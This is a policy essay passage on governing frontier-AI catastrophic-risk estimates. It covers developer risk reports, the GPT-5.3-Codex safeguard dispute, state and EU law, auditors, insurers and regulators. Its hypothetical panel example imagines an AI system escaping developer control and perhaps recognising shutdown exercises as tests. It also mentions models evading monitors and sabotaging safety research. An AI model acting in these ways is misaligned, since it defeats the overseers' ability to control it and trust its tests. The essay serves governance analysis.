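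The companies don't collect a range of estimates, so the closest thing they have to an admissible range is the list of dangers they choose to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that its threat modelling is sufficient. It considers eight routes by which a misaligned model could do catastrophic damage, from sabotaging safety research to undermining a government's decisions. This analysis would leave out an estimate of 1 in 100 that came mainly from a ninth route. That has the same effect as leaving E off the panel, though nobody has rejected a number.

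The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may find errors, but Anthropic trained Claude, and the assessment is about whether models like it can be trusted.

Developers also influence the tolerance limit itself. For the invented regulator, this limit was the benefit of a release divided by the loss from a catastrophe, so doubling the estimated benefit doubles the acceptable probability of catastrophe, even if the risk estimates stay the same. Anthropic's policy also has the company explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and its February 2026 report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic existing as a leading AI company.

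### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. Gallagher notes that OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is activating the associated safeguards, but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the required standard.

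OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI's staff may have read the rule in good faith as they described. But the company had written the rule and could have made it clearer, and it benefited from the narrower reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, partly for this reason. OpenAI's reading also shifts the burden of proof, because a model can avoid the safeguards if nobody has shown that it has the relevant ability, even though nobody can measure that ability well. The complaint doesn't show that the model was dangerous, and no independent body had the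 power to settle the question before release.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, has described the same pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in by making unreasonable judgements.

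Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that a developer that paused alone would leave the field to less careful ones. The change gave staff less incentive to understate risk, because they could now report a high risk without automatically stopping the company's work. But it also made a high rating less likely to stop that work.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A 1% change in that valuation is $15 billion, while the maximum penalty under California's SB-53 for breaking a published safety framework is $1 million per violation.

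### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

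In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, but outsiders can't judge whether that happened without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed.

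Colleagues might become more cautious about speaking up even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because they can't see the evidence either. The effect would be greatest when few people hold the dissenting view. Suppose one employee thinks the risk is 1 in 100, and the dismissals reduce the chance that this person speaks up from 90% to 50%. The chance that decision-makers never hear the estimate rises from 10% to 50%. If five employees held the view and decided independently whether to speak up, it would rise from 1 in 100,000 to only about 3%. Nobody has published evidence on whether OpenAI's staff have become quieter.

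### The case for relying on insiders

Developers' staff know things about their systems that nobody else does, such as how a model behaves during training, how often it evades its monitors and what the next model can do. METR needed Anthropic's private data before it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A regulator that excluded everyone with a financial interest would lose the people best able to say whether a test result was typical.

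Many insiders have also warned of dangers that their employers might prefer to play down. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed him.

The companies have sometimes acted against their apparent financial interest. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development that month, and AI stocks fell. Anthropic said in August that it had no plan to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release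 of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

This is good evidence that insiders' views aren't simply a product of their pay, but weaker evidence about the estimates a regulator needs, because most of the warnings concern AI as a whole over several years. Hubinger was also one of the two internal reviewers of the 2025 report that found a very low risk from Anthropic's existing models. His two views could be consistent, since one is about models already in use and the other is about what the industry may build. But a regulator can't treat an insider's alarm about the future as proof that the same person judged this year's release strictly.

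Critics such as Andrew Ng attribute the warnings to large companies' wish to limit competition. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calling legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive "regulatory capture". High estimates may also attract investors, because they imply that the technology is powerful.

This explanation is less convincing for a company that raises its own risk rating and holds back its own models, although Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. Martin describes the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would slow down if it were sure the others would not take advantage. A company in that position could sincerely want rules for everyone and also profit from them, so showing that it would profit doesn't settle what it believes.

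### Safety groups, their donors and evaluators

The same definition applies to people outside the companies.

| Who | Financial interest | Career interest | Ideological interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's assessors | Salary and shares | Promotion, and good relations with managers | Belief that their company should lead |
| Safety campaigners | Donations from people worried about AI | A reputation built on warnings | Belief that AI may end humanity |
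| Outside evaluators | Fees or grants | Continued access to models | Often concern about AI, which drew them to the work |
| Academic sceptics | Grants and consultancy | Earlier predictions that the danger is exaggerated | Belief that AI is an ordinary technology |

Campaign groups control less money than developers, but a small organisation may depend more on one donor than a large company does on one product. Campaigners could usually earn more elsewhere, which suggests that conviction matters more to them than money, but strong conviction can also distort an estimate.

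The AI Safety Index is a useful source on the companies, but its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose marks for not joining its campaign. Two of the seven graders also lead advocacy organisations. The institute names all the graders but keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether the campaigners marked more harshly than the academics.

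Hiscott and Hendrycks' article on Anthropic's share sale has a similar conflict of interest. It reports a statement by more than 1,000 people criticising the company. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter that carried the article, led the statement, and the article discloses the centre's role. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a nominal salary.

Donors also have mixed interests. Dustin Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which has supported many AI safety groups, and was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Someone with such connections might want people to take the danger seriously and also want Anthropic to succeed, so it's hard to predict whether these interests would raise or lower an estimate.

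Evaluators depend on developers for access even when they take no fee, so they have a reason to avoid offending them. METR's record is some evidence that it resists this pressure. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The criticism evidently did not end the relationship, since METR had more access by the autumn than before. Evaluators who lost access after criticising a developer would be harder to find, because they would have less to publish.

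Firms that charge for their work are closer to the court experts in Murrie and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. It also warns against choosing teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI developers. Taken literally, that warning would not cover a firm that got 90% of its income from AI developers.

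A regulator might try to be fair by excluding everyone with an interest on either side. Suppose A, who gave the lowest estimate, works for the developer, and E, who gave the highest, works for a safety group. Under the worst-case rule, dropping both changes the decision from refusal to acceptance, because only E's estimate was over the limit. If the regulator instead had to show that every estimate exceeded the limit, dropping both would make a ban easier. Removing both extremes helps whoever bears the burden of proof, even if the regulator applies the same standard to everyone.

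## Who should hold the power to admit estimates

A regulator has to hear from people with an interest in the outcome and let someone else decide which of their estimates count, because excluding them all would not make a panel neutral. Whoever decides will depend on others for their appointment, money and information. For now, developers mostly decide, because no law in California, New York or the European Union clearly gives anyone else that power.

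### Legal duties in December 2026

California's SB-53 places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them and reviews the results before release. The developer therefore both estimates the risk and sets the criterion for accepting it. It must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside assessment.

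The legislature decided how bad a catastrophe has to be but not how probable. A risk counts if it is "foreseeable and material", which could describe a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might protect a dissenting estimate. A company that called a risk negligible while hiding an employee's estimate of 1 in 100 could be violating this ban. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the company could answer that it had considered the estimate and thought it wrong.

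The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management, but it makes them disclose evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without mandatory outside verification, the state may catch only fairly egregious violations. It quotes California's own expert report, which concluded from the history of tobacco that transparency alone is not enough.

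California nearly went further in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required third-party audits, according to Lawfare. It would also have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

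New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could perhaps use that power to make developers report dissenting estimates.

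In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign it must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They estimate the probability and severity of each, in numbers or in words, and write and justify their own criteria for accepting the risk. They must normally bring in outside evaluators, but the code allows exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act, including by testing models itself and requiring developers to restrict or withdraw them.

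| Jurisdiction | Who estimates the risk | Who sets the acceptance criterion | Rule on which estimates to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer, subject to the Commission's powers | None, though the code lists dangers to examine |
| California | The developer | The developer | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer | None so far |

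If assessor E sent an estimate of 1 in 100 to a developer in any of these places, the developer would have no explicit duty to count it, answer it or tell anyone it had arrived.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the problem in a September 2026 essay, writing of the company's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights. On 30 November he proposed five principles for federal legislation, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and control over the pace of progress across the industry.

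Under the first principle, a developer would assess the risk whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test the model, and the government could block it if it posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee would check the company's safety practices. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei would also have companies share key sensitive information about serious incidents with independent evaluators or regulators.

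Outsiders with that much access could discover an estimate the developer had left out. But the principles don't require anyone to look for one, and they don't define an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's draft bill from October was a little more specific. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model found to "imminently risk" killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. This again specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how probable.

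Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't block models through arbitrary, secretive judgements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still wants the government to have the power, because he thinks trusting companies to weigh their own risks is worse. A good process can make officials explain their judgements, even though it can't remove the need for them.

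David Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. A $5 million assessment, for example, would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year, but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

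This is a good argument about which companies the law should cover. The October draft classed models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, a tenth of California's threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10²⁷. Sacks said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue threshold like California's would deal with most of his objection, but it would also exempt small developers whose models might be dangerous, particularly models that anyone can download and modify.

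Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, raises a different objection. He wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A threshold that limited the law to the largest companies wouldn't answer this objection, because the law could still let those companies choose their testers, set the standard of evidence or decide which dangers to examine.

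Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on approval before release, and notes that the European Union's strict liability rules begin on 9 December 2026. Under liability alone, no public body would have to admit estimates in advance, because the developer would act on its own estimate and courts would deal with any harm afterwards. That could work for harms the developer can pay for, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to worry about much larger ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a passage in which Amodei calls for both liability and regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

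### Seven candidates compared

The table describes each body in its usual form. A law could change many of the entries.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | Can it add an omitted estimate? | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal auditors | Developer | Developer | Nearly everything | In internal reports | Executives or the board |
| Auditors the developer hires | Developer | Developer | What the contract allows | In their own report | Developer can reject their advice |
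| Licensed private verifiers | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | What the licence requires | If the licence allows it | Licensing authority |
| Insurers | Developer, perhaps under a duty to insure | Developer | What the developer discloses | Only through the price | A rival insurer with a lower price |
| Regulator's staff | Government | Taxpayers or an industry levy | What the law lets them demand | Yes, if the law allows it | Ministers or courts |
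| Scientific panel | Government or scientific bodies | Public funds | What others pass on | Usually only as advice | Regulator |
| Elected body | Voters | Taxpayers | Testimony and briefings | Yes, by passing a law | Voters or courts |

Internal auditors can read messages, watch training and talk to colleagues without negotiating access, so they would probably be the first to learn that an employee shared E's view. The European code asks companies to give someone responsibility for internal assurance, and an auditor who reports to the board has some protection from executives who want to release a product. But the board also answers to shareholders, so internal auditors are useful for finding estimates but badly placed to have the final say on them.

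### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders can't judge a developer from published documents alone, because some safety information has to stay secret and takes expertise to interpret. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, who publish conclusions that investors can use. AI auditors would likewise see inside models, read governance records and interview staff. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

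Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the first, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more private information and less trust. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so an audit today could miss an estimate that a company was determined to hide.

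The auditor's instructions matter as much as its access. Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. If none of these requires the company to consider dissenting estimates, the company could leave out E and still pass the audit. Brundage and colleagues partly deal with this by letting auditors choose their own criteria instead of only validating the company's.

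The obvious objection is that the developer would pick and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have their own interest in the growth of auditing.

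Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" would give private bodies more authority. Governments would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Officials understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private regulators could hire specialists and would compete to find better methods.

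American legislators have begun to use versions of this idea, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them from liability. A California bill that offered certified developers protection from liability failed in the latest session.

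In the essay, the law professor Gabriel Weil objects that competition may favour lax verifiers, because a strict one risks losing customers if developers choose who verifies them. Hadfield would answer that the government can withdraw a lax verifier's licence, but the government would struggle to identify one from its results. Suppose a strict verifier passes only systems with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, while a lax one passes systems with a 1 in 1,000 risk. After each has certified 100 systems, the chance of there having been no catastrophes is about 99% for the strict verifier and 90% for the lax one. The government would have to check the verifiers' reasoning instead, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped they would supply.

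The government could keep private verifiers but assign them to developers itself, perhaps by lot, and pay them from a levy on developers. New York already plans to charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of administering their disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Developers would still fund the verifiers' work, but they couldn't reward a verifier for ignoring E.

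### Insurers

Weil would replace hired verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to study the system carefully. It could refuse cover, raise the premium or demand better safeguards. Nobody would need to decide whether E was a proper expert, because an insurer that found E's argument convincing would charge more.

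Competition between insurers could nevertheless let the lowest estimate set the price. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover and five insurers share the views of assessors A to E. Ignoring profit and running costs, A's insurer would charge $10,000 a year, D's would charge $500,000 and E's would charge $100 million. The developer would buy from A's. But if each insurer could cover only $2 billion, the developer would need all five and would pay E's insurer $20 million of a total annual premium of about $20.2 million. Whether the lowest or the highest estimate determines the price would therefore depend on how much cover each insurer can provide.

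The second problem is that the loss could far exceed the cover. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, $10 billion of cover would put only 1% of the damage on insurers. No insurer expects to pay claims after human extinction. Compulsory insurance looks most useful for accidents that are large but that insurers could still pay for.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the American government to require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The exercise wouldn't depend on insurers selling policies, and it would let officials compare loss figures from many firms before any disaster.

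But a loss figure doesn't answer E's question, because an insurer can work out what an attack on the power grid would cost without knowing whether AI makes such an attack likely. The exercise would be more useful to the regulator for setting the tolerance limit, which would fall by half if insurers showed that a catastrophe would cost twice as much as expected. Someone would also have to choose which disasters to price, and might leave some out.

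### Regulators, scientists and elected bodies

A regulator's staff can have powers that private bodies lack, such as the power to demand documents, add an estimate to the record or block a release. The staff's pay also doesn't depend on pleasing one developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch.

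An agency can use this power only as far as its staff and time allow. The institute was commenting on a proposed framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through by default, including any with omitted estimates that it hadn't had time to find.

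Politicians can also weaken an agency. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers and that the Trump administration reorganised it. An agency's staff may also hope for jobs in the industry. One author of *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI, while another author has joined the California office that receives developers' reports. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but they are a reason for the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues want for auditors.

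Hatheway proposes a network of independent research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and funding from both government and philanthropy. They would test models before and after release and publish the results. A scientific panel drawn from these institutes could serve as the evaluators in a hazard study. Few people would be available for it now, because nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Philanthropists also have views about AI risk, so a mix of funders would make the institutes more independent, but not fully so.

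The European Union already has a scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects for their expertise and independence from developers. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model it suspects of posing a serious risk across the union. E could try to persuade the panel to send one. The panel can't stop a release, though, and the Commission decides how to respond.

Elected bodies have the best claim to decide how much danger the public should accept, because voters would bear that danger and can vote them out of office. But they have the weakest claim to judge whether the model behind an estimate is sound. A legislature that voted on each estimate would probably split along party lines, and companies would lobby it over each one.

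### Splitting the question of fact from the question of caution

A government could ask scientists whether each estimate is defensible and ask elected representatives how much caution to apply. Neither group would then need the other's authority. This division works only if scientists can judge whether an estimate is defensible without also deciding how much caution to apply.

Scientists can't keep value judgments entirely out of the decision to admit an estimate. They must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on which mistake is worse. A higher standard keeps out more badly supported estimates but also more correct warnings. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. The reply that scientists need only report probabilities and leave others to act on them doesn't help here, because the scientists have to accept or reject each estimate.

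Deciding how cautious to be also depends on facts. Elected representatives who want to set a limit by comparing benefits with losses need to know how large both are, and they can't safely rely on the developer's estimate of the benefits.

Still, representatives can make many of the value choices in advance and write them down. They can define the catastrophe, set the limit, decide who bears the burden of proof and state how strong the evidence must be. The scientific panel can check the claimed benefits and losses before the legislature sets the limit, and apply the standard to the estimates afterward.

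### The five assessors under a divided procedure

Suppose a legislature adopts the limit of 1 in 10,000 and the worst-case rule, and tells the scientific panel to use 95% confidence wherever there are test results. If the panel rejects someone's figure, it must substitute the highest figure that the evidence can't exclude at that confidence level. A levy funds the panel, and the members serve long, overlapping terms so that no single government appoints them all.

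Suppose for simplicity that the only serious danger is the system escaping its developer's control. All five assessors put the chance of an escape at 1 in 20 and disagree only about whether people would then stop the system. The developer has run 150 exercises in which people tried to shut down escaped copies on an isolated network. The panel decides whether the exercises are realistic before it sees the results, so that its members can't adjust their view to suit the verdict. It judges them realistic, then learns that people shut down the copies every time.

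| Estimate | Chance that people fail to stop it | Decision | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Reject | Treats two shutdown teams as independent, though both rely on one alarm |
| B: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Admit | Consistent with the exercises, and explains each assumption |
| C: 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,500 | Admit | The same |
| D: 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Admit | The same |
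| E: 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | Reject | Would imply about 30 failures in 150 exercises |

There were no failures in 150 exercises, so the highest failure rate the panel can't exclude at 95% confidence is about 1 in 50. Multiplying that by the 1 in 20 chance of escape gives 1 in 1,000, which the panel adds as its own estimate in place of E's. The admissible range now runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the regulator refuses the release. If the panel had been able to strike out E's estimate but not add its own, the highest estimate would have been D's and the regulator would have allowed the release.

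The panel's own estimate now decides the verdict, so the panel publishes its calculation, the estimates it rejected, and the verdict with and without each figure. The developer appeals to a tribunal, arguing that nobody on the panel believes the risk is really 1 in 1,000. The objection is fair, because the figure is an upper limit and not a best guess. But the panel was following the legislature's instruction, so the tribunal refers the developer to the legislature. The tribunal can send a decision back if the panel ignored evidence, misapplied the standard or failed to give reasons, but it can't substitute its own number.

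The developer then runs 850 more exercises, again without a failure. At 95% confidence, the panel's estimate falls to about 1 in 6,700, which is still over the limit. If the legislature had chosen 80% confidence, the estimate would be about 1 in 12,400 and the release would pass. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the result depends on how cautious the legislature chose to be. After only the first 150 exercises, the regulator would have refused the release at any confidence level above about 26%. At 95%, the developer needs about 1,500 successful exercises in all, and it can work this out before it starts.

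E appeals too, arguing that the system may have recognised the exercises as tests and let people stop it. The present verdict is already a refusal, so this appeal can't change it, but it would matter once the developer reached 1,500 exercises. If the panel agreed with E, the exercises would no longer count against E's estimate, however many there were. A confidence level can't show whether an exercise resembles a real emergency. The tribunal therefore has to hear excluded assessors as well as the developer. If only the developer could appeal, the tribunal would never correct a mistake that had led to a release.

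Ministers might still want the system released, perhaps because a hostile country is about to deploy a similar one. Under this division they would have to ask the legislature to raise the limit, because they couldn't ask the panel for a lower estimate. To raise it after the first 150 exercises, the legislature would have to vote openly to accept a risk of 1 in 1,000.
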